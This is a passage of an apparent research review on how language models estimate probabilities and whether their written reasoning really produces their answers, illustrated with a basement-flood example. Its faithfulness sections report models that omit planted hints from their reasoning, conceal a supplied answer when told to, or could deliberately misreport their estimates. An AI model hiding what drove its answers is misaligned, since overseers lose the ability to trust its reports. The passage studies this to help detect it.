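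5. The program combines the fitted probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the values that apply:

P(flood) = p₁ × … × pₙ / [p₁ × … × pₙ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

If the fitted probabilities are 0.8 for the high river, 0.7 for the poor drainage and 0.4 for the new pump, the answer is 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.036) = 0.86. On the log-odds scale, the formula is a sum, 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.83. A factor in BIRD can therefore raise the answer as well as lower it, unlike a factor in a compounded estimate.

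The formula is exact only under the strong assumptions that the list of factors is complete, the factors are independent of one another, and the starting odds are even. Suppose heavy rain and a high river each have a fitted probability of 0.8. Together they give 0.94, even if the river is high only because of the rain and adds no new information. Small risks are a particular problem because the rating scale has nothing between 0% and 20%. A model that correctly estimated the homeowner's risk at 1.8% would have to report either 0% or 20%.

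Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of conditions in everyday scenarios. Both conditions in a pair made the same outcome more likely, and human annotators had judged which one supported it more strongly, or whether they supported it equally. Each system gave a probability for each condition without seeing the other. Compared with the human judgments, BIRD's probabilities had an F1 score of 0.59 (F1 measures accuracy in sorting cases into categories). GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 0.29, and random guessing would score 0.33.

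GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it was shown both conditions side by side and only had to pick the stronger one, so it could compare conditions better than its probabilities showed. BIRD's fitting step added little. A simplified version skipped fitting, gave every factor value 75%, 50% or 25% depending on which outcome the value favored, and scored 0.57. Most of the improvement came from listing factors and matching them to the case, so a user has little reason to rely on the difference between a fitted 0.72 and a fitted 0.78.

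The human judgments also test only the order of the probabilities, not their calibration. When the task was to choose the more likely outcome, BIRD beat step-by-step reasoning by less than two percentage points on each of three datasets with Llama 3.1. With the older Llama 2, it did worse than step-by-step reasoning on two of the three.

A BIRD user can see the factors, the values the model matched to the case and the probability attached to each, and can replace a fitted probability with a better one. But the model also generated the factors, rated their combinations and did the matching, so any mistake it makes about how basements flood will carry over into BIRD's table, however orderly the table looks.

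### Weights a user can change

*IDEA* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) relaxes several of BIRD's assumptions. It learns a probability for the model's "unlikely" instead of fixing it at 20%. It also adds terms for pairs of factors that interact. When a description leaves several factors unspecified, the model fills them in together, so that, for example, a high income tends to come with a steady job. With Qwen-3-32B on 500 pairs like BIRD's, IDEA scored 0.69, compared with 0.52 for BIRD and 0.34 for step-by-step reasoning.

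IDEA's formula is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of factors on the log-odds scale, and users can change the weights. In a loan example, setting the weight of credit history to zero raised the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. He and colleagues compared this with telling a model in words to ignore a factor, which removed only 6% to 43% of its influence. In a user study, experts who edited the weights corrected 38% of IDEA's errors, while giving the equivalent advice in words to a model reasoning step by step corrected 12% of that model's errors.

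Setting a factor's weight to zero removes it from the formula, but the factor may still affect the answer. The model still reads the applicant's credit history before it guesses the factors that the description doesn't specify, so the history could affect those guesses. He and colleagues describe IDEA's probabilities as calibrated, but their main tests measure only accuracy and ranking. The weights summarize how a language model rated hypothetical cases. A homeowner with a new pump could change the pump's weight and see exactly what difference it makes, but would still need evidence for the new weight.

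*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a system that breaks a probability estimate into additive contributions from individual facts. For each fact, PRISM prompts the language model for a probability with and without that fact, alongside different sets of other facts, and averages the change in log-odds. This average is the fact's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. PRISM then adds all the contributions to a base level.

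In one of the stroke predictions, PRISM compared an 82-year-old woman with a healthy 40-year-old man. Her hypertension added 1.64 to the log-odds of stroke, her age 1.17, her smoking 0.85 and her heart disease 0.66, while being female subtracted 0.08, for a total of 4.24. Adding this total to a base risk of 1%, or −4.60 in log-odds, gives an estimated stroke risk of 41%.

The result of this sum depends heavily on the base risk. If the base were 3%, the same contributions would give 68%. Nan and colleagues took the base from a language model and noted that this choice doesn't affect their main scores, which depend only on how the cases are ordered. A user who wants to know an actual risk does need a good base, and should take it from outside statistics where they exist.

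PRISM's gains in accuracy were small. With GPT-4.1-mini, it ranked a random stroke patient above a random person without a stroke 81% of the time, the same as the average of ten direct answers. It did one to three percentage points better on three other datasets, with a standard error of two or three points. On a test with hospital notes, it did slightly worse than the average of five direct answers. Even its faster version takes about a minute and a half per case.

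The breakdown is the better reason to use PRISM, partly because it exposes mistakes. For one hospital patient, the direct answer was a 35% chance of readmission within 30 days and PRISM's was 79%. The patient was readmitted. But two of PRISM's eight factors, one about the patient's recent course and one about whether the acute problem had resolved, consist of the same sentence. PRISM gave that sentence a contribution of 0.10 under one factor and 0.83 under the other. Without the 0.83, the estimate would drop to 62%. A reader can catch this mistake in the breakdown but not from the 79% alone.

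### Near-certainty from 39 routes

*CHAIN* shows how a formula can turn a language model's modest judgments into an extreme probability. The model extracts causal links from documents, such as one event enabling another, and gives each link a strength between 0 and 1. A program then looks for chains of links that lead to the subject of the question. It multiplies the strengths along each chain, giving less weight to old or remote evidence, and combines the chains for and against the event.

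One question was whether IBM would launch an AI product under the name "Sovereign Core" by February 28, 2026. The program found 39 chains, 34 of them in favor, and computed a probability of 0.99999. The language model had read a summary of the evidence and estimated 0.60. CHAIN takes a weighted average of the two figures, with at most 60% of the weight on the chains, so its final answer was 0.6 × 0.99999 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84.

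The formula gives numbers this extreme because it treats the chains as independent, as with the overlapping routes to a flood. With 34 chains in favor and five against, each with a strength of only 0.3, it would still give 0.99997. The program discards a chain that shares too many links with a stronger one, but two chains with different links can still originate from the same press release. The chains also supported a broader claim than the one in question, that IBM was expanding in this market, and even 34 of them provide little evidence about what the company would call its product.

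IBM did launch it, so 0.84 scored better than 0.60 would have. But one success can't justify a probability of 0.99999. If IBM had chosen another name, only the cap would have protected the user from a badly wrong forecast.

Randomly shuffling the strengths among the links raised the average Brier score by only 0.0002. Reversing the direction of the links had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by more than five percentage points. The strengths seem well suited to an audit because each is a number attached to a specific claim, but a user who checked them all would be checking numbers that hardly affected the system's performance.

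In about half of the forecasts analyzed, the program found no usable chain and used the language model's own estimate as the final answer. Overall, CHAIN had an average Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.253 for direct answers from the same models. Some of this improvement probably came from the documents CHAIN could use. When CHAIN and three other retrieval systems worked from the same small collections, CHAIN scored 0.226 and the best of the others scored 0.230.

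### Putting a computed probability into words

Vandeventer and colleagues propose having an external model do the calculation and the language model write up the result. This avoids some of these problems, but the write-up can introduce other errors.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of an imaginary prediction system and asked them to describe it. In one scenario the system predicted catastrophic floods. The prompt contained 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

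The researchers scored whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values, and penalized it for phrases it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its use of phrases closely matched the ranges experts assign to them. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how spread out the probabilities were. Stating the spread directly in the prompt didn't help, so the models had trouble with choosing the words rather than with the statistics.

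The test's scoring was somewhat too strict. Even its most uncertain predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a model could reasonably never answer "completely uncertain" and lose points for it. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the probabilities, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. If an external model gave the homeowner a flood risk of 1.8% with a plausible range from 0.4% to 6%, the assistant would probably convey that a flood is unlikely, but might not convey that the risk could be three times as high.

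Readers and models can also assign different probabilities to the same word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was over "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

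Most models also assign higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people do. If an assistant uses these words the same way when it writes, a homeowner who is told that a risk is "unlikely" will infer a lower probability than the assistant's estimate. The models also assigned higher probabilities than people did to "likely" and "probable". This gap was slightly smaller on average, but the difference between negative and positive words was too uncertain to establish.

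Petridis and colleagues then asked each model to turn a number into a phrase and, in a separate query, to turn the phrase back into a number. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made each model's readings more stable and increased the differences between models. A homeowner who consults two assistants could therefore get the same word from both for noticeably different risks.

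These readings are for words in isolation, and a word's meaning can shift with what it describes. But no single word could reliably distinguish a 1.8% risk from a 6% one, and that difference may decide whether a backup battery is worth buying. The homeowner should ask the assistant to repeat the external model's figure and range as numbers, alongside any words it uses.

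## Experiments on whether the written steps produce the final number

The model may have calculated the 1.8% from the four flood factors, or it may have settled on "about 2%" first and then written factors to match. Matching factors are easy to find. Suppose the model starts from 2% and writes 0.40 for the storm, 0.30 for the river and 0.25 for the pump. These multiply to 0.03, so the last factor, for the damage, has to be near 0.67. The model writes 0.60, which looks reasonable and brings the total to 1.8%. The factors 0.50, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 would have worked too. Each number is plausible and the arithmetic is correct, so the homeowner would have no reason to object.

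### Why reading the steps isn't enough

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the problem precisely, using short chains with a starting expression, an intermediate result and an answer. For example, a model might start with 3, double it to get 6, and add 1 to get 7. A stepwise reasoner computes the 7 from the 6 it has written, while a skip-step reasoner computes it directly from the 3. Both write the same text, but if a researcher replaces the 6 with a 10 and lets the model continue, the stepwise reasoner answers 11 and the skip-step reasoner still answers 7.

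*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had two experts judge faithfulness by reading. They labeled almost 1,200 chains of reasoning from four models, on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology, looking for signs such as skipped steps or an explanation that starts from the answer. They judged the reasoning unfaithful in 185 of the 790 cases with a correct answer (23%) and in 204 of the 393 with a wrong one (52%). The experts agreed closely, but neither could observe what the models had computed. Their labels reflect how suspicious the text looks, and a set of flood factors fitted well to the final number wouldn't look suspicious.

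The written steps can be accurate even if the model settled on its number before writing them. It could have worked through the storm, the river, the pump and the damage internally, then described that calculation correctly. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes of its own experiments that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it is written before or after the decision.

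### Early experiments, 2023 to 2025

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" introduced one of the standard tests, in which researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and ask for an answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, the remaining sentences did not change it. Other experiments delete a step or put a mistake into it. In a resampling experiment, researchers keep the text up to a certain step, let the model write the rest many times, and see how much the answers depend on that step.

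Researchers plant hints to test whether the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer. They ask a question with and without a remark such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B and the reasoning never mentions the expert, the reasoning has left out a cause. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that when a bias in the prompt suggests an answer, models write arguments for it that look independent of the bias. According to Basu and Chakraborty's *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) found faithfulness rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models.

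Failing to mention a hint is a specific fault that doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning was useless. The homeowner can easily test for it by asking for the flood risk in one new chat, then asking the same question in another and adding that a neighbor guesses 10%. If the total rises and the assistant presents higher factors without mentioning the neighbor, at least one factor reflects the neighbor's guess rather than anything about the basement.

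*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that models sometimes give answers that don't match their written steps, a form of unfaithfulness that a reader can see. Models decoded words in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet, writing out the letters one at a time before giving the word. Sometimes they replaced an unlikely string with a more common one, so a model that had written S, T, A, Z might still answer "STAY". This can correct a mistake in the letters, but it can also change an unusual word that the model had decoded correctly. In an estimate made by multiplying probabilities, the same tendency would produce a final number that isn't the product of the factors, which a reader could check with a calculator.

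In the best-known example, from 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is a valid way to add the numbers, so checking the explanation would reveal no error. Because the model gave the explanation after it had answered, the example shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong, but not that a model ignores steps it writes before answering.

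Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that this kind of tracing takes a lot of labor and covers only individual examples. Larger studies therefore mostly change the written steps and check whether the answer changes.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

The broadest of these studies, by Basu and Chakraborty in March 2026, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, with several hundred examples for most of them. Each model reasoned step by step. The researchers then removed one sentence from its reasoning, showed the model the question again with the remaining sentences, and recorded whether the answer changed.

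| Model | Answer changed, film reviews | Answer changed, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

On medical questions, deleting a sentence from Claude's reasoning changed its answer 1.7% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call most of this reasoning decorative. They attribute the higher rates for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards successful outputs.

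Redundancy could explain the low figures even if the model uses its written steps. If two sentences each say that a film is "very, very slow", deleting either one leaves the other, and the answer shouldn't change. Two independent lines of reasoning are enough to make the deletion of any one step harmless, so Basu and Chakraborty are mistaken when they reply that a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000. The question also remains available to the model, so it can work out a missing step again. The deletion test clearly missed some effect of the steps on the mathematics problems, where almost no single step was necessary but DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 55 percentage points higher with written steps than without them.

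The high figures are doubtful for another reason. Film reviews have only two possible labels, so random guessing would recover the original answer half the time, but o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time when shown the review and one sentence from its own reasoning. Probably the researchers' software couldn't find an answer in many of the replies and counted them as changes. The researchers found a similar fault on another task, and correcting it cut Claude's rate from 73% to 3.5%. They also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The study therefore provides stronger support for the claim that single sentences often matter little than for the claim about training.

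A deletion test on the flood estimate would remove the line about the pump and have the model give the total again. If the model still answered 1.8%, the 0.25 may not have affected the total, or the model may have filled in the same 0.25 itself.

### Unfaithful answers and uncertain answers

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026), Liu, Zhang and Lei had a language model map which steps logically support which later ones. They then measured how much the probability of each step, and of the answer, depended on earlier text. Any dependence on text outside a step's logical support counted as unfaithful. In the flood estimate, the total should depend only on the four factors. If "1.8%" became less likely when the researchers hid an earlier remark that houses nearby rarely flood, that dependence would count as unfaithful.

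The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. Model uncertainty tended to be higher for answers with a larger unfaithful share, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Neither this share nor the one for the whole chain was consistently related to whether the answer was correct, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the steps were faithful.

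The measure responds to concealment. When the researchers gave the largest model the answer in advance and told it not to mention this, the unfaithful share of the answer's dependence rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the other. But part of the link with uncertainty is probably built into the measure, since hiding a remark can't much change an answer the model is almost sure to write anyway.

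"Uncertainty" here also refers to token probabilities. After writing 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.60, a model may assign a very high probability to "1.8%" as the next text, even if it has little information about the basement. The measure would then not flag the total, even if the model had chosen the 0.60 to reach it.

### When the model needs its written working

The best evidence that written steps can affect the answer comes from harder tasks. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed a number in one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue from there. This gives the model less chance to start over than a fresh prompt would.

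With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the altered number led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 64.5% of cases on long arithmetic expressions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%. Raising a number by one had about the same effect as doubling it. Across all of Gemma's tasks, mistakes early in the chain led to wrong answers more often than late ones.

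Jia and Mu conclude that a model relies on its written steps when the task is hard for it. This fits the arithmetic well, because a small model can't evaluate a long expression without writing down intermediate results. The word problems may also differ because the original numbers are still in the question, so the model can go back to them. A third model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning, followed mistakes much less often, in 3% to 17% of cases depending on the task. It frequently corrected the mistake, although the researchers found that whether a case was classified as correcting the mistake or ignoring it depended heavily on their instructions to the model that classified the cases.

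All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the threshold for a hard problem changes as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

When a model multiplies four decimals to estimate the chance of a flood, the written factors probably do determine the result in most cases, as in the long arithmetic. But unlike the long arithmetic, the flood question can also be answered without any working, since a model can always say "about 2%" straight away. So even when the model really does calculate the result from the factors, it may have chosen them to match an estimate it had already formed.

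### Forecasts with and without the reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on real forecasts in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied models built by Eternis, a company that employs some of the researchers. The models read news articles, answer a question about a future event with a short phrase such as a name, and state how likely the answer is to be right.

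The researchers made the 32-billion-parameter version skip its reasoning by giving it an empty reasoning section. Its average confidence on each question barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. On 67% of questions it gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found something similar on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and two tasks involving software tools. When they interrupted Qwen3-4B after every sentence, its answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases.

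The written reasoning can influence the number in a particular run even if the average stays the same. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used resampling to show that differences between passages of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities two other models stated for the same case. The homeowner could get 1.8% from one run and 4% from another because the reasoning differed, even if a direct question would have produced much the same average.

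Sarfati and colleagues also removed one news article at a time from the prompt of the 8-billion-parameter version. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The true share may be lower, because each probability was an average of only three runs and some of the shifts could be due to chance rather than to an influence missing from the reasoning.

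When they added a misleading article instead of a planted hint, the model disclosed the influence much more often. It accepted the false evidence and mentioned it on 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The difference may be because forecasters are supposed to cite news articles. For the homeowner, an assistant may accurately name the flood report it relied on even when that report is misleading.

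### Changing one factor in a probability chain

None of these experiments alters a factor in a compounded estimate, and a search for one that does found none. Such a study could start from the assistant's own chain, change the pump factor from 0.25 to 0.50, and let the model write the damage factor and the total. The response of the answer would be

β = [ln(new answer) − ln(old answer)] / [ln(new factor) − ln(old factor)]

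β is 1 if the total doubles to 3.6%, which means the factor has its full effect. It is 0 if the total stays at 1.8% and 0.47 if the total rises to 2.5%.

The study would also have to record how the model reached its total. The model might keep the damage factor at 0.60 and state a total that isn't the product, or it might lower the factor to 0.30 so that the product is still 1.8%. Lowering the factor would be the clearest sign that the model chose the total in advance, because the chance of heavy damage once the pump has failed shouldn't halve just because the failure was more likely. An experiment that changed only the last factor couldn't reveal this, since the model would have no later factor to adjust.

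Some changes in the final number would occur with any edit to the written steps, so the experiment would need controls. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted single sentences into the reasoning of a model choosing moves on a grid. A neutral sentence that named no move still changed the model's preferred move 9.6% of the time. In a flood study, the control could be a reworded line that keeps the 0.25. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) used a similar control inside the model. Replacing a belief encoded in the model's internal numbers changed its recommendations, while a random replacement had almost no effect.

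Researchers would also have to make the edit in the model's raw reasoning, which developers of open models provide and most commercial developers don't. Users of commercial systems usually see the answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. If the model settled on 1.8% in its hidden reasoning, changing a factor in the answer or the summary would come too late to show how it reached that number.

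If the homeowner tells the assistant to assume a pump factor of 0.50 and checks that it answers 3.6%, this only tests whether the assistant follows an instruction. The assistant would pass even if it had chosen the original factors to fit a total. For a more informative test, the homeowner could ask for each factor in a separate chat, stating the earlier conditions each time and never mentioning the total. The assistant then has much less opportunity to adjust the factors to one another. If the product is repeatedly around 6%, the original factors may have been fitted to a total, although the change in wording could also explain part of the difference from the original estimate.

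Calculating the product with code, as BRANCH does, removes the doubt about the last step. With the flood factors, changing 0.25 to 0.50 in the code must change the output to 3.6%. The homeowner still has to see the program's output, because a model can misreport it. The code also can't show where the 0.25 came from.

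## Comparing stated probabilities with a model's decisions and internal states

If an assistant's stated probability of 1.8% reflects a stable estimate, that estimate should also influence its advice and the bets it recommends. Researchers who can inspect the model might also find the estimate in its internal states. If the 1.8% is only plausible text, it need not match the model's recommendations or its internal states.

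### One estimate behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder looked for such an estimate in nine models. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social science experiments in which one group might score higher than another. They asked each model 16 questions about every case.

One question asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to pick a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these set the terms of the decision in one of three ways. For example:

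- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 5%.
- Decide whether to screen, if missing a sick patient is 19 times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 19 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise.

All three versions have the same break-even point of 5%. So does the homeowner's bet, which costs $5 and pays $100 after a flood.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number per case, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies randomly around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

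log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

Each decision question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if α is 8.83 and β is 3, the model accepts the bet 4% of the time when z is 1.8%, 50% when z is 5%, and 90% when z is 10%.

The researchers fitted the formulas to one set of cases. For each new case, they then inferred z from some of the model's answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. Allowing a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

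The stated probability alone was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that the other answers gave together. For example, if the other answers together ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ordered 87% correctly, the share would be (0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or about 93%.

This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability is connected to its decisions. The score measures only how well the model's answers predict one another, so it isn't evidence of accuracy.

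The match was also weaker in less capable models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. A weaker assistant may therefore refuse a bet more because of the word "bet" than because of the probability.

The lowest break-even point in the experiment was 5%, so none of these decisions could distinguish a belief of 1.8% from one of 4%. The homeowner would need longer odds, such as 30 to 1, which breaks even at 3.2%, or 100 to 1, which breaks even at 1.0%. If money is the only consideration, an assistant that puts the risk at 1.8% should decline the first bet and accept the second when asked about them in separate chats.

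### Why one run is not enough

In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder found that the sampled reasoning accounts for about half the variation in the probabilities a model states for the same case. They took 30 cases of each kind and had a model write five passages of reasoning about each case, without requiring a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage.

Suppose an assistant's flood estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs, with half of the variance coming from the reasoning and half from generating the final number. Averaging four final numbers generated from the same reasoning reduces the standard deviation to 0.79 points, and averaging more of them can't reduce it below about 0.71. Averaging the estimates from four new chats reduces it to 0.5, because the reasoning is also regenerated. Neither method removes a bias that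 is consistent across runs.

For a compounded estimate, the share that comes from the reasoning is probably higher than half, because the written factors largely fix the total.

The reasoning affected decisions as well as numbers. Answers that followed the same passage usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages. So if the homeowner gets 1.8% in one chat and asks in another whether to buy a backup battery, the advice may rest on a different estimate.

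This experiment used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, which are not the strongest models, and "half the variation" doesn't specify how large the variation was. Potash found that wording adds further variation. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests of stated confidence use only one wording, so they can't detect this variation.

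### Information missing from the stated number

A stated probability can predict a model's decisions well and still omit something that influenced them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for such omissions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical tasks on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In separate chats, they asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

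Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the estimate looks perfectly calibrated. In the other chats, the model diagnosed 20 of these patients with heart disease. Of those 20, 12 have it, compared with 18 of the remaining 80. The diagnoses therefore carried information about who was sick beyond the stated 30%, which means the 30% did not include everything the model used.

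Yamin and colleagues tested four models on the four tasks, and all 16 model-task combinations failed this test. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't fix the problem. For most models, however, the stated probabilities left out only a modest amount of information. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For heart disease, the average reduction across models was 16%.

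Some of this could be noise. If the stated probability varies from chat to chat, a decision from another chat adds information just as a second reading from an unreliable thermometer would. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this by inferring the model's belief from all 16 answers. When they used that inferred belief instead of a single stated number, they found that the decisions of highly capable models added very little information.

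The two papers share an author, Bryan Wilder, and both find that a strong model's stated probability is a good but incomplete summary of what drives its decisions. They differ in emphasis because Smolin and Wilder mainly measure how well the stated probability predicts the model's other answers, while Yamin and colleagues test whether the model's decisions contain information about the truth that the stated probability lacks. A stated probability can predict the other answers very well and still leave out such information.

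Yamin and colleagues also checked that decisions moved toward a diagnosis as the stated probability rose. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with passing, and Llama failed on childhood fever. The researchers show mathematically that a model that passes both tests behaves like some nearly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated belief. But they point out that a sophisticated enough model could pass while deliberately misreporting its estimate.

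Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily satisfy the law of total probability. An assistant's advice could therefore be consistent with its 1.8% estimate even if its judgments about the storm, the river and the pump are inconsistent with one another.

### Averaging over the numbers a model might write

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can learn more from a single answer than the number it states. Before a model writes a probability, it assigns a token probability to each number it might write. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) averages these numbers, weighting each by its token probability. If the model assigns a token probability of 0.5 to "2%", 0.3 to "1%" and 0.2 to "5%", the result is 2.3%, although the most likely answer is 2%. The standard deviation of the possible answers, 1.4 percentage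 points here, measures the model's uncertainty about which number to write.

The 0.5 serves only as a weight here, not as the chance of a flood.

Soru and Marshall's system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. But the system also searched for news and trends and corrected its forecasts using the outcomes of other events, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the averaging helped. Averaging also has little effect once a model has written out its factors, because nearly all the weight then falls on their product. The average wouldn't capture the variation between passages of reasoning.

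Asking a model a yes-or-no question and reading the token probability of "yes" is riskier. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tried this with two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, and the records of 660 hospital patients. They used the models to estimate pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before further testing. Both the token probabilities and the stated probabilities ranked sick patients above healthy ones about as well as a coin toss would.

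The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. They looked fairly well calibrated for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, but not for heart failure, which 11% had, as one would expect from a nearly constant answer of one third. The narrow range could also result from how the researchers extracted the numbers, so it is weak evidence about newer models. But it shows why a token probability needs testing against outcomes before anyone uses it as a risk estimate.

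*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found token probabilities promising for predicting whether a model had answered a medical question correctly, whereas stated confidence was consistently too high. Predicting whether an answer is correct is a different task from estimating the chance of an event such as sepsis or a flood.

Token probabilities also depend on phrasing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a rewording that adds no information, the model assigns them 0.20 and 0.40. The total for phrases that mean "urgent" is 0.60 both times, so adding their probabilities removes this effect of wording.

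Even the 0.60 needs a correction before it can be read as the probability that the case is urgent. Dixon fits this correction to cases whose probabilities are known independently. In tests on financial text, the phrase-based estimates did better than the numbers the same model wrote. Fitting the correction for floods would first require a set of basements with reliable risk estimates.

### Recovering probabilities from a model's embeddings

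A model also represents a question as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to extract probabilities from embeddings without using correct answers. They relied on the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1.

Researchers collected embeddings from Gemma 2 9B for 1,728 questions about dice and for the opposite of each question, such as rolling a 5 and rolling any other number. They then trained a small network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild the embedding from them. The network also had to produce the embedding of the opposite question when the sign of the first number was flipped.

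Log-odds change sign when a probability p is replaced by 1 − p, so the log-odds of 20% are −1.39 and those of 80% are +1.39. The first number, z, can therefore serve as an estimate of the log-odds, and the probability is e^z / (1 + e^z).

On 480 new questions, the sum of the model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.04 for the recovered probabilities. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate. Both methods had a typical error of about 30 percentage points, even though counting outcomes gives the exact answer to these questions.

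A user can also make a pair of stated probabilities coherent without looking inside the model, by dividing each by their sum. For example, answers of 0.30 and 0.90 become 0.25 and 0.75. For coherence, this worked as well as using the recovered probabilities.

The constraint also doesn't determine the scale of z. If z is −4.00, the event has a probability of 1.8%. Halving every z would change this to 12%, and the probabilities of the event and its opposite would still sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale when converting z to a probability, and for a small risk this choice could affect the estimate more than anything the method finds in the embedding.

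They suggest extending the method to the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), which would be directly relevant to compounded estimates.

### Probes for confidence

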